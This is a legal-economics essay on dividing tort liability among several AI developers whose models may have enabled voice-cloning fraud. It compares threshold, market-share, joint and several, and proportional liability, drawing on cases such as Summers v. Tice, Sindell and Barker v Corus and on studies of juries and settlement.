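Shavell extends the accident model to several parties and finds that two companies can profit from being hard to tell apart. Each gains 75 from an activity with a 10% risk of causing an accident that costs 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the gain, so neither should go ahead. A company operating alone would pay for all its accidents, so it would not go ahead. When both operate, half of each company's accidents become untraceable, and neither pays for these because c is exactly 50% for each. Expected liability falls to 50 per company, so each makes a profit of 25 while society loses 50.

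In Shavell's example, the companies agree to do this, but they need no agreement to continue. Once both are active, a company that stopped would lose its profit and gain nothing. Under proportional liability, each would pay 500 for every untraceable accident, so its expected liability would return to 100 and neither would engage in the activity.

AI developers could create the same confusion by removing watermarks, the hidden signals in a model's output that identify it. If two developers cause 50 frauds each and both use watermarks, each pays $50 million. If both remove them, c is 50% for each and neither pays anything. If only one developer removes its watermark, it gains nothing, because the missing watermark points to its model. The threshold rule therefore gives both developers a shared interest in opposing any watermarking standard.

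When the companies are unequal, the larger one can end up paying for harm caused by the smaller one. Another of Shavell's examples replaces the 10% background risk in the main one-party example with a second company. The larger company again pays 350 for 300 of harm and may withdraw when it should continue. The smaller one pays only 50 for 100 of harm, so it continues an activity worth 75 to it when it should stop. The smaller company could fix the first problem by paying the larger one to stay in business, but rival developers would have to agree on risks that neither can verify.

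### Ways to make someone pay

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third hunter 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from one of the two guns, but nobody could tell which. The California Supreme Court found both men negligent, shifted the burden of proof on causation to them, and held each liable for the whole damage because neither could prove he had not caused the injury.

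This solution depends on the number of suspects. Each hunter had a 50% chance of being the cause, so neither could show that he was probably innocent. All three voice-model developers can, because the chance that they did not cause a given fraud is 55% for A, 65% for B and 80% for C. If such statistics are enough to rebut the claim, all three escape liability again. A statute that shifts the burden should therefore require a developer to show that its model could not have been the one used, for example by producing complete logs.

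The legal scholar David Kaye sought to minimize mistaken payments and derived a different rule, under which the defendant most likely to have caused the harm pays the whole loss, even if that probability is below 50%. Here A would pay $100 million for the 45 frauds it caused, and B and C would pay nothing. Liability now changes abruptly between first and second place instead of at 50%. If A prevented 11 of its frauds, its total would drop to 34, just below B's 35. A would then owe nothing, and B would owe $89 million.

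The California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) introduced market-share liability. Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she attributed to DES, a hormone drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The court declined to apply *Summers* as it stood because the supplier might not be among the five companies before it. It held that if a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug her mother might have taken, each must pay part of the judgment in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the dose in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell's birth.

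New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). According to *Write This Down* (Page, 2019), a maker there can be liable for its market share even when the evidence clearly shows that the plaintiff could not have taken its drug. AI developers would gain nothing under this rule by keeping logs that clear them. But if a court lets developers clear themselves, it has to recalculate the others' shares each time one does. Once C proves that its model had no part in a fraud, c rises to 45/80, or 56%, for A and to 44% for B. Under the threshold rule, A would then owe the full loss because of C's records.

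The table compares the rules for the 100 frauds, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the three models are equally dangerous, so market shares match causal shares, and that defendants who are jointly and severally liable recover each other's shares in full.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims receive | Victims receive if C is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
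| Shifted burden that statistics can rebut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted burden with joint and several liability, as in *Summers* | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Likeliest defendant pays | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Market-share liability | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Proportional liability | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

### Who bears an insolvent company's share

Joint and several liability ends up costing each developer the same as proportional liability unless one of them cannot pay. British law applied both rules within a few months in 2006, in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by breathing asbestos.

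In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with mesothelioma had breathed asbestos dust at several employers in turn. Doctors could not tell whose dust had caused the disease, so no worker could prove causation against any employer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a worker needed to show only that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk. Nobody had asked the court to divide the damages, so each employer was liable for the whole loss.

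*Barker v Corus* (2006) raised a question that *Fairchild* had left open, which was how much each employer should pay. Vernon Barker had worked with asbestos for a company that later became insolvent, for a predecessor of Corus, and as a self-employed plasterer. The Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk, which depends on factors such as the length and intensity of the exposure. Victims and their families therefore had to bear the share of any employer that had gone out of business.

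Victims' groups and trade unions protested, and less than three months later Parliament reversed this part of the decision. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases and lets it claim contributions from the others. An insolvent employer's share now falls on the solvent employers and their insurers.

The Act can be harsh on a minor contributor. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld full liability for an employer whose asbestos had increased a worker's risk by only 18% over the risk from the general environment. c is therefore 0.18/1.18, or 15%. Proportional liability would have awarded 15% of the loss, and the threshold rule would have awarded nothing.

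If C is insolvent in the voice-cloning example, each victim receives $800,000 under the approach in *Barker*. Under the Act's approach, each receives $1 million, and A and B must cover C's $20 million. They could divide it in proportion to their own shares, so A would owe about $56 million in total and B about $44 million. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that American law usually divides an insolvent party's share this way. In the California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

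The result is much harsher if A and B are the ones that become insolvent. C would then owe $100 million for $20 million of harm, and a careful developer might leave the market because its rivals cannot pay their shares. But without joint liability, victims would recover only 20% of their losses. Joint liability is easier to defend if the law also requires developers to carry insurance, because solvent developers would seldom have to cover anyone else's share.

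The California Supreme Court faced the same choice for market-share liability in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) and chose several liability, under which each maker pays only its own share. If the makers of 90% of the DES are in court, the plaintiff receives 90% of her loss. This partly answers Justice Richardson's warning, in his *Sindell* dissent, that the companies California courts could reach would end up paying for all the others.

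### Products of unequal danger

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI. A few very large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some injuries may appear only years later, as they did with DES. Lior gives AI-assisted gene editing as a possible source of such delayed injuries. Lior also expects market-share liability to encourage companies to document and track their products.

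Courts have seldom used market-share liability outside the DES cases. Rostron, in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), counts five other products in reported cases: mineral spirits, a gasoline additive, a vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. Courts usually refuse because the products are not "fungible". That word can mean that buyers use the products interchangeably, that nobody can tell them apart, or that they are equally risky. Rostron argues that only equal risk matters for dividing liability by sales, and that when risks differ, courts should adjust the shares instead of rejecting the claim.

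AI models clearly differ in risk. One developer may block requests to imitate a stranger's voice while another fulfills them. Shavell gives the necessary correction:

causal share = (market share × hazard) / (the sum of market share × hazard over all producers)

Hazard here means the harm per unit of use. Imagine another market, with developers D, E and F, in which F's model causes four times as much harm per use as the others:

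| Developer | Usage share | Relative hazard | Usage × hazard | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| E | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 19% |
| F | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 50% |

If these models cause $100 million of harm, a court that divides liability by usage alone would charge F $20 million, although F caused $50 million of the harm, and would charge D $50 million instead of $31 million. Even with the correct shares, F's c is exactly 50%, so nobody would pay under the threshold rule.

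Unadjusted shares also weaken F's incentive to make its model safer. Suppose F can add a safeguard that lowers its hazard to 1 and prevents $37.5 million of harm. Under usage shares, its bill would drop from 20% of $100 million to 20% of $62.5 million. F would save only $7.5 million, and D and E would save the other $30 million, so F would reject the safeguard if it cost $10 million. With shares weighted by hazard, F's bill would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million, and it would install the safeguard. Shavell shows that, in general, when courts use fixed market shares, a company saves only its own market share of any harm it prevents.

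Lior's point about documentation also depends on hazard. D's share of the harm is smaller than its share of usage, so it gains from logs that show which frauds did not involve its model. F's share of the harm is larger than its share of usage, so it would rather pay by usage than keep logs that reveal the difference. Market-share liability would encourage record-keeping mainly among the safer developers, unless the law penalizes missing records.

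### Data on usage and hazard

To apply the formula to AI, a court needs a measure of usage that fits the harm. In *Sindell*, the California Supreme Court counted only sales of the drug DES for preventing miscarriage. Similarly, a court hearing a voice-cloning case would need each developer's share of voice cloning in the relevant period and region. Using total revenue or user counts would assign too much liability to companies whose users mostly write code.

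Rostron suggests several ways to estimate relative hazard, each of which has a counterpart for AI:

- Product tests, which Rostron proposes for vaccines. Evaluators could send the same set of fraudulent requests to every model and record how often each one complies.
- Expert assessments of relative risk, as with asbestos brake pads. Specialists in fraud could judge how convincing each model's output is, which a count of refusals would miss.
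- Injuries that investigators have traced to particular makers, which Rostron would use to divide liability for untraced gun injuries. Police records of frauds in which the scammer's account is known could serve the same purpose.

Traced cases seem the most direct evidence because they measure harm, so a court doesn't need separate estimates of usage and hazard. But they give the wrong shares if some developers are easier to trace than others. Suppose investigators can trace 80% of the frauds that D and E cause, because both keep good logs, but only 20% of F's. Of 100 frauds, they would trace 25 to D, 15 to E and 10 to F. The traced shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, which don't reflect the extra danger of F's model at all. F caused 40 of the 50 untraced frauds, or 80%, but a court relying on traced shares would hold F liable for only 20% of them. The court could correct for this by dividing each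 developer's number of traced frauds by the proportion of its frauds that investigators can trace. Auditors could estimate that proportion by staging harmless test frauds with each model and checking how many investigators can attribute.

Open-weight models are the hardest to include, because people run them on their own machines. Download counts are a poor measure of usage, since one copy may serve thousands of scammers and another nobody. Users can also remove the safeguards, which makes tests of the original model unreliable. A court might combine records from companies that host open models, data from computers that police seize from convicted scammers, and forensic analysis of recordings. This would produce a wide range of estimates, and the court would have to decide who bears the uncertainty.

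Leaving open models out would be worse. In Shavell's example, three large companies each have 30% of the market and small companies share the remaining 10%. Each large company should pay 30% of the damages, even if nobody can sue the small ones. If those three split the total, each would pay 33%. If open-weight models caused 40% of voice-cloning frauds, leaving them out in the same way would increase the other developers' payments by two-thirds.

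Rostron accepts that no method of dividing liability works if it is unclear whether this kind of product caused the injury at all. Proportional liability can partly solve this problem by multiplying the probability that the product caused the injury by the defendant's causal share among the possible suppliers. In the running example, c, the probability that a model made the difference to a given fraud, was 40%. If several developers could have supplied that model and F's causal share among them is 50%, F should pay 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of each loss. If a court divided the whole loss among the developers, they would also pay for the 60 frauds that would have happened without AI.

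### Companies along one supply chain

All these methods assume that one company caused the harm and the others did not. That assumption doesn't fit companies that build a product together. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) separates the choices behind an AI system's output into layers, including what the model should optimize, its training, its deployment, the user's prompt and monitoring after release. Different people often control these layers, and Hilbert says existing law has a gap on what share each of them owes.

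Suppose a developer trains a companion chatbot without safeguards for minors, and an app company markets it to teenagers. A teenager suffers $1 million of harm that would not have happened if either company had acted differently, so c is 100% for each. If each paid c × L, the victim would receive $2 million, so the court has to divide the loss on some other basis, such as fault or control.

Any division of liability weakens each company's incentive to prevent harm. If a developer and an app company each pay half of a $1 million loss, neither will spend $600,000 on a safeguard that would prevent the whole loss, because each would save only $500,000. But companies in the same supply chain usually have contracts with each other, so the app company can pay the developer $300,000 towards the safeguard, which leaves each of them $200,000 better off. Rival developers have no such contracts, so it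 matters more that each one's share is correct.

Joint and several liability suits a supply chain better than a group of rivals, because each company in the chain caused the whole harm. Lior recommends it when several people or companies control an AI agent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the EU's product liability directive also uses it when several companies are liable for the same damage. Colorado has chosen differently for discrimination suits over automated decisions. From January 2027, courts there must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

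The model bill from the Future of Life Institute applies joint and several liability across what it calls the value chain. Under section 6, it covers any frontier developer, distributor or deployer of a defective model that caused harm, "to the extent the person's acts or omissions were a proximate cause". When dividing the bill among defendants, courts must consider:

- how far each one's contribution was a proximate cause of the harm
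- how far its decisions contributed to the defect
- its access to information about the model's behavior and risks
- how close its actions were to the harm in time and function

A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others. Section 5 makes every frontier developer that contributed to the model a manufacturer, including the developer of the base model and one that released the weights. A developer can avoid this by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and so caused the harm. But this defense does not cover modifications that the developer should have known the release would enable, such as removing safeguards from open weights.

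The bill also voids any contract that requires another company in the chain to cover the frontier developer's liability under the bill. This prevents a large developer from passing its risk to a small app company that cannot test the model. It also prevents a deployer from taking on the risk when the deployer is better placed to control it. The two can still agree on who installs and pays for safeguards.

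The phrase "to the extent" in section 6 could mean that a company is fully liable once it is a proximate cause, or that it is liable only for the part of the harm it caused. The second reading would turn joint liability into several liability, so a state that adopts the bill should specify which meaning it intends. A more serious weakness is that the section covers only the chain of the model that caused the harm. The voice-cloning victims cannot identify that model, so section 6 would not help them against A, B and C.

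A legislature could cover both situations by dividing liability proportionally between chains and holding the companies within each chain jointly liable. If A distributes its voice model through an app company, their chain would owe 45% of each $1 million loss, or $450,000. A victim could collect the full $450,000 from either company. If the court put 70% of the fault on A and 30% on the app company, A would pay $315,000 and the app company $135,000 after settling between themselves. Neither would owe anything for B's or C's frauds.

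### How mock jurors divide the fault

In the United States, juries usually decide how to divide fault, and some jurors may want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the first two rounds of their mock-juror experiment, published in November 2026. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

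Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. When they had to reassign that fault, it often did not go to the deployer. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If each defendant pays its own share of a $1 million loss, the deployer owes $300,000 under the second split. It would owe $550,000 if the AI's 15% had been added to the deployer's original 40%.

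In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of these participants had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but after allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift away from the deployer in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The model bill stops a developer from pleading that its AI acted autonomously, but does not specify how a jury should reassign blame it would otherwise put on the AI. A drafter could add an instruction to count the AI's behavior as the conduct of the companies that built and deployed it.

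The last round tested rules with a liability cliff, a percentage of fault at which liability changes abruptly. Under one of these rules, a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be made to pay the other defendant's share as well. Only 10 of 258 answers (4%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2%) among participants who had learned only gradual rules. Nine of the ten moved in the victim's favor. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable with little risk that jurors would invent fault to help a victim. Joint and several liability would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but not when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

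The result is less reassuring for the threshold rule, which depends on the probability of causation rather than shares of fault. The participants also worked alone, and in some of the cases few of their initial answers were close enough to a cliff to test whether it influenced them. None of them faced the choice a jury would have with A, B and C, where honest estimates of 45%, 35% and 20% leave the victim with nothing, but a small increase in A's figure would bring full compensation.

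## Weighing fairness, mistaken verdicts and litigation cost

The main argument for proportional liability is about the incentives it gives developers. Defenders of the threshold rule usually argue that it sends less money to the wrong people, treats defendants more fairly and costs less to run. These arguments are stronger for a single injury than for thousands of similar claims against one developer.

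### How much money goes to the wrong party

Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, judges a rule by how much money it can be expected to misallocate, counting both damages that a defendant pays for harm it did not cause and damages that a victim should have received but did not.

Suppose the court awards x, which is somewhere between zero and L. With probability c, the defendant caused the harm and owed L, so the award is too low by L − x. With probability 1 − c, it owed nothing, so the award is too high by x. Then:

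expected error = c(L − x) + (1 − c)x = cL + (1 − 2c)x

If c is below 50%, every dollar awarded increases the expected error, so the best award is zero. If c is above 50%, every dollar awarded reduces it, so the best award is L. At exactly 50%, all awards from zero to L have the same expected error, and the threshold rule awards nothing. So no partial award has a lower expected error than the threshold rule.

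For a loss of 100 and a c of 40%, the threshold rule awards nothing, and its expected error is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Proportional liability awards 40, which is 60 too little if the defendant caused the harm and 40 too much if it did not. Its expected error is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. The difference between the two rules' expected errors is largest when c is 25% or 75%, where it is 12.5% of the loss.

Kaye gives a dollar wrongly paid the same weight as a dollar wrongly withheld. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds that courts and textbooks offer little justification for this except that there is no obvious reason to do otherwise. Kaye concedes that equal weights are harder to defend on efficiency grounds when a large business faces a person with few assets. Most suits against the leading AI developers fit that description.

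But unequal weights only move the threshold. If a dollar wrongly withheld from a victim counts w times as much as a dollar wrongly taken from a developer, the court should award full damages whenever c exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 2, the threshold is 33%. If c is 40%, the weighted error is 60 with full damages, 72 with proportional damages and 80 with none.

The result changes if one large error is worse than several small ones with the same total. Losing $1 million may ruin a family, while ten families might each survive losing $100,000. Suppose the badness of an error grows with the square of its size. If c is the probability that the developer caused the loss L, the court should choose the award x that minimizes c(L − x)² + (1 − c)x². That award is x = cL, which is proportional liability. For a loss of 100 and a c of 40%, the expected squared error is 4,000 under the threshold rule and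 2,400 under proportional liability.

Spottswood (2021), in *Proof Discontinuities and Civil Settlements*, compares this effect to insurance because proportional liability spreads the risk of a wrong verdict over more people. In the running example, the threshold rule leaves 40 fraud victims $1 million short each. Under proportional liability, all 100 receive the wrong amount, but no award is off by more than $600,000.

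Shavell's more basic objection is that errors matter only through their consequences. People care whether a product injures them and whether they are compensated, but few care for its own sake whether a company paid for harm it did not cause. A court that only minimizes errors may also let every maker of a carcinogen escape liability, because none is more likely than not to have caused any particular cancer. Kaplow makes a similar point about medicine, where nobody would recommend surgery at a 50% chance of disease without asking how the operation affects sick and healthy patients. Kaplow would likewise judge liability rules by how much harm they deter and how much useful activity they discourage.

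Kaye's result therefore matters little to a legislator who cares only about deterrence, but more to someone who thinks a wrong verdict is bad in itself. Even then, the result holds only if errors are counted claimant by claimant. Over the 100 frauds in the running example, those errors total $40 million under the threshold rule. They total $48 million under proportional liability, which pays the 40 victims whom the model harmed $24 million too little and the other 60 people $24 million too much. If we instead measure error by the developer's total payment, the threshold rule is wrong by $40 million and proportional liability is exactly right.

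Kaye considers damages weighted by probability more suitable when the same defendant may face the same kind of claim repeatedly, because errors under an all-or-nothing rule can then all favor the same side.

Partial damages are even easier to defend when the only doubt is which of several companies caused the harm. All the voice-cloning victims deserve full compensation, and proportional liability gives it to them if the three developers can pay. The only errors are in how much each developer pays. For a loss of 100 and probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, the expected error is 100 under the threshold rule, because the victim deserves 100 and receives nothing. It is 63.5 under proportional liability and 55 if the most likely developer pays everything. But over many claims, the errors in what each developer pays cancel out under proportional liability, so Kaye calls them "hardly a cause for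 alarm".

### Paying for harm the company probably did not cause

Many people believe that nobody should have to pay for a harm unless a court is reasonably sure they caused it. Proportional liability violates this principle. If c is 10%, the developer pays a tenth of the loss despite a 90% chance that it did not cause the harm.

Shavell accepts that the principle favors the threshold rule but gives two reasons to limit its weight. The principle is most compelling in criminal law, where courts punish people, whereas civil defendants only pay money, which often comes from an insurer. It also matters less for large firms than for individuals. By this reasoning, an uninsured student who releases a small open-weight model has a much stronger claim to the principle's protection than OpenAI or Google.

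A deeper version of the objection comes from corrective justice, from which Pelled derives the threshold rule. The claimant is asking the court to change the existing situation, so must prove the case. The parties are equals, so neither side's account should need more support than the other's, which puts the threshold at 50%. The award must also correspond to something that could have happened. In the running example, the developer owes a given victim either $1 million or nothing, so an award of $400,000 is certain to be wrong.

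Some corrective-justice theorists also object that proportional liability abandons the requirement of causation. Pelled finds this unconvincing, because the threshold rule makes a doctor pay in full even when there is a 45% chance that the patient would have suffered the harm anyway. Both rules make defendants pay without certainty that they caused the harm. Suppose the loss is 100 and the probability of causation, c, is 55%. Averaged over all cases, defendants who caused no harm pay 45 per case under the threshold rule (0.45 × 100) and about 25 under proportional liability (0.45 × 55). A developer worried about paying for harm it did not cause should therefore prefer proportional liability whenever c is above 50%.

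When courts estimate the size of a loss, they already make awards that match no possible set of facts. If an injury ends someone's career, they usually base lost earnings on an average. In Pelled's example, two people earn 10 and a third earns 30, so the average is about 17, which nobody earns. Pelled thinks corrective justice requires courts to use the median instead, which is 10 here. Whether or not that is right, a drafter who expects judges to resist partial damages can cite this practice as evidence that they can work with averages.

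The main reply to the fairness objection is that a developer facing many claims pays the right total. Pelled tests this reply with a case structured like the running example, in which a power plant's pollution causes 40 of 100 lung cancers among its neighbors. Pelled agrees that paying each sick neighbor 40% of their loss divides the risk of error justly between the two sides, but this is distributive justice. Corrective justice applies to each pair of parties separately, so overpaying 60 people cannot make up for underpaying the other 40.

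This answer has a serious drawback, since the threshold rule leaves the wrong to all 40 unrepaired every year. A rule that repairs 40% of each wrong seems closer to the aim of corrective justice, even if no single award is correct. But the reply about totals doesn't help a small app company that faces only one lawsuit in its lifetime. If c is 40%, the company pays $400,000 towards a $1 million loss that it probably did not cause, and it will have no later cases to offset the error.

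Pelled makes one exception, for cases where the victim knows that one of several careless defendants caused the harm but not which one. If the court rejects the claim against each of them, it acts as if none of them caused the harm, though it knows one did. Pelled says proportional liability may then be the lesser evil, even from the standpoint of corrective justice.

Unlike corrective-justice theorists, Pressman argues that partial damages are fairer and more efficient in all areas of tort. Public opinion also matters, because jurors may resist a rule they consider unfair. Bregant and Dillof (2024), in *Fairness and Uncertainty in Torts*, compare a possible move to partial damages with the earlier move to comparative fault, which first let courts award a careless victim part of a loss. In two surveys in 2022, they collected about 4,000 responses from more than 1,300 people on the relative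 fairness of basing damages on the single most likely account of events and making them proportional to the probability that the claim is valid.

Their proportional rule covers every element of a claim, including whether the defendant was careless. A person could reasonably think it unfair to make a company pay when it may have done nothing wrong, but fair to make a proven wrongdoer pay for harm it may have caused. So opinions about the broader rule are only indirect evidence of how people would view a statute that uses proportional liability for causation alone.

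### More suits and more to argue about

Shavell expects proportional liability to increase the cost of litigation in three ways. More victims will sue, because they can recover something even when the probability that the defendant caused their harm is below 50%. More suits will go to trial, because the parties can disagree about the exact probability as well as about whether it exceeds 50%. Trials will also cost more, because the jury has to determine the exact probability and claimants will sue every company that might have contributed to the harm.

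These costs can cancel out the benefit of better incentives. In the running example, proportional liability leads the developer to install a $5 million filter that prevents $20 million of fraud, a net gain of $15 million. But 80 victims remain, and each now has a claim worth $250,000. If each suit costs the two sides $200,000 together, litigation costs $16 million, more than the filter's net gain. Under the threshold rule, nobody would sue. If a single $3 million proceeding could set c for all the victims, and each claim then cost $10,000 to process, the total would be $3.8 million.

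The cost of an individual suit is a serious obstacle to recovering smaller losses. Spottswood cites a survey of Utah lawyers in which fully litigating a typical car accident case cost each side $46,375. In a separate study, the median jury award in such cases was about $15,000. If c is 40%, a scam victim who lost $20,000 would expect only $8,000 and would not sue alone. Unless victims can join their claims, the developer pays nothing, as it would under the threshold rule.

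The main difference between single and repeated injuries is therefore the cost of litigation. When a family sues over a suicide, the court has to work out c from one person's history, and most of that work is useless in the next case. When thousands of people fall for the same type of scam, one good study can be used in all their cases until the developer changes the model. The threshold rule is even cheaper for such a group if c is clearly above or below 50%, because the court needs only a rough estimate. If c is close to 50%, the whole $100 million in the running example may depend on one percentage point, so both sides have reason to spend heavily on experts.

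In *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages*, De Mot and Miceli (2014) model how much the parties spend on a trial. Their results contradict Shavell's expectation that proportional liability makes trials more expensive, except in very weak and very strong cases. More depends on winning under an all-or-nothing rule, so each side spends more. In an evenly balanced case over $1 million, where both sides have equal costs of gathering evidence, the model implies that each side spends $250,000 under an all-or-nothing rule and about $167,000 under proportional liability. The saving shrinks if evidence is cheaper for the side with the stronger case.

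The model covers only the higher stakes, not the extra work of estimating an exact probability, which was Shavell's reason for expecting higher costs. It also deals with doubt about whether the defendant was careless, rather than whether the defendant caused the harm. Shavell may still be right about AI cases in which c depends on new research.

### How the cliff affects settlement

Most lawsuits never reach trial, so a small effect on settlements could matter more than the cost of each trial. In Spottswood's model, both sides are too optimistic. They settle if the gap between what the claimant expects to win and what the defendant expects to pay is smaller than their combined savings from avoiding a trial.

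Suppose a trial costs each side $20,000 and a settlement costs each side $5,000, so settling saves them $30,000 in total. In one of Spottswood's examples, the claimant expects the jury to be 63% confident that the defendant is liable, and the defendant expects 38%. Under proportional liability, their forecasts of the award on a $100,000 claim differ by $25,000, which is less than the savings, so they settle. Under the threshold rule, the award depends only on whether the jury's confidence exceeds 50%. The claimant sees a 90% chance of winning and the defendant sees an 11% chance of losing, so their forecasts differ by $79,000 and they go to trial.

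The threshold rule makes settlement easier when both sides expect the same winner. In another example, the claimant expects the court to be 83% confident in the claim and the defendant expects 64%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Under the threshold rule, the claimant's chance of winning is almost 100% on the first forecast and 88% on the second, a gap of only 12 points. For a $200,000 claim, the two sides' estimates of the expected award differ by $38,000 under proportional liability and $24,000 under the threshold rule, so they settle only under the threshold rule.

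Spottswood simulated a million cases that resembled American state-court litigation. Most were over less than $10,000.

| Simulated cases | Settled under the threshold rule | Settled under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 61% | 65% |
| More than $100,000 at stake | 11% | 9% |
| More than $1 million at stake | 6% | 2% |

Proportional liability increases settlements overall, but not by enough to offset many extra suits. Out of every 100 cases, 39 remain unsettled under the threshold rule and 35 under proportional liability, so proportional liability would leave more cases unsettled if it raised the number of suits by more than about 11%. The suits over deaths that AI developers now face also fall in the table's bottom rows, where the threshold rule produces more settlements. Spottswood adds that fear of a very large judgment, which the simulation leaves out, might increase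 settlements under the threshold rule even further in such cases. However, the model assumes that both sides have similar information, which is unlikely if only the developer has seen its logs and evaluations.

Experimental evidence is more favorable to proportional liability. Masterman (2026), in *Proportional Recovery And Incentives To Settle*, randomly assigned people to consider legal claims under either traditional or proportional rules. Those under proportional rules were 12 percentage points more likely to settle and accepted offers that were about 8% smaller. Participants responded to written scenarios, so the size of the effect may differ in real suits.

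Masterman also warns against awarding partial damages only to claimants with a low c, because courts then get the drawbacks of proportional recovery without the savings from easier settlement. An AI liability statute that awarded c × L when c is below 50% and the full loss when c is above 50% would have this problem.

Leshem and Miller's *All-or-Nothing versus Proportionate Damages* (2009) considers settlement together with the defendant's earlier decision whether to obey the law. It finds that an all-or-nothing rule usually produces the highest rate of compliance but may lead to more litigation. Shavell describes the opposite trade-off, in which proportional liability gives better incentives but costs more to administer.

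Leshem and Miller's finding, like Demougin and Fluet's similar one, disagrees with Shavell's largely because the models differ in what is uncertain. According to De Mot and Miceli, Leshem and Miller's results depend on one party having better information than the other. The results therefore apply better to a dispute over whether a developer skipped a safety test than to one over whether a scammer would have succeeded without the developer's model.

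Lavie's *Stepwise Liability* proposes a compromise that does not require the court to state a probability. American claimants usually have to survive a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the claim is plausible, and then a motion for summary judgment, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Under the proposal, a claimant could stop after either stage and collect a fixed share of the loss, for example 20% after the first and 35% after the second. A claimant who won at trial would recover the full loss.

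Suppose that a victim survives each motion only if c is at least equal to the share of damages paid for surviving it. In the running example, each of the 100 victims has a c of 40%, passes both stages, and stops there because they would lose at trial. The developer pays $35 million for $40 million of harm. With the filter, 80 victims have a c of 25% and pass only the first stage, so the developer pays $16 million for $20 million of harm. The filter therefore saves the developer $19 million in damages, close to the $20 million of harm it prevents, and no court has to calculate c exactly.

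The scheme still has a small cliff at each stage, and Lavie acknowledges that it could attract petty claims and raise legal costs. If claimants who continue and lose can keep what they have already earned, they risk only their own legal costs by going on, so many will. If they have to give it up, most claimants with a c well below 50% will take the money and stop.

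## Drafting a partial-damages rule from models already in use

A legislator who wants proportional liability for AI developers can borrow from existing rules. About half of the American states award part of the loss in some medical cases, and programs for nuclear workers in Britain and the United States have long based payments on a probability of causation. These rules differ in what they compensate, how they compute the fraction, whether they also reduce awards when the probability of causation, c, is above 50%, and whether they set a minimum probability.

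### The harm or the lost chance

The loss-of-chance doctrine awards partial damages for reducing the victim's chance of a better outcome. Pressman traces it to *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English case about a beauty contest. The organizer failed to notify a semi-finalist in time for her to take part in the selection of the twelve winners.

American courts now apply the loss-of-chance doctrine mainly to medical negligence. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and he died. He would probably have died anyway, so under the all-or-nothing rule his family would have received nothing. The Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim for partial damages. It reasoned that refusing would give doctors "a blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance of survival was below 50%.

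The Massachusetts high court decided two such cases in 2008. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, the jury found that a doctor's negligence had raised a patient's risk of dying of stomach cancer from 62.5% to between 95% and 100%. The court upheld an award of partial damages for the death. In *Renzi v. Paredes*, the risk rose from 42% to 70%. That patient would probably have survived with proper care, but c was still only 28/70, or 40%.

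A 2015 survey that Pressman cites found that 24 states had adopted some version of the doctrine, 17 had rejected it, four had deferred the question, and five had not addressed it. Two of those five have since declined to adopt it. In 2020, North Carolina's Supreme Court left the decision to the legislature, and Hawaii's held that the state's existing causation test already took lost chances into account.

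English courts have refused to extend *Chaplin* to medical injuries. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a hip injury that a boy had suffered in a fall. He developed a permanent disability, which he would have had a 75% chance of developing even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded 25% of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords reduced this to nothing because the fall had probably made the disability inevitable. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The Lords rejected the claim by three votes to two. A British statute on AI would therefore have to introduce partial damages explicitly.

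American courts justify partial damages in two ways. Some treat the death as the injury and relax the standard of proof for causation. Most treat the lost chance itself as the injury, and the claimant can prove that loss on the balance of probabilities. Recent drafts from the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of American law influence courts, also treat the lost chance as the injury.

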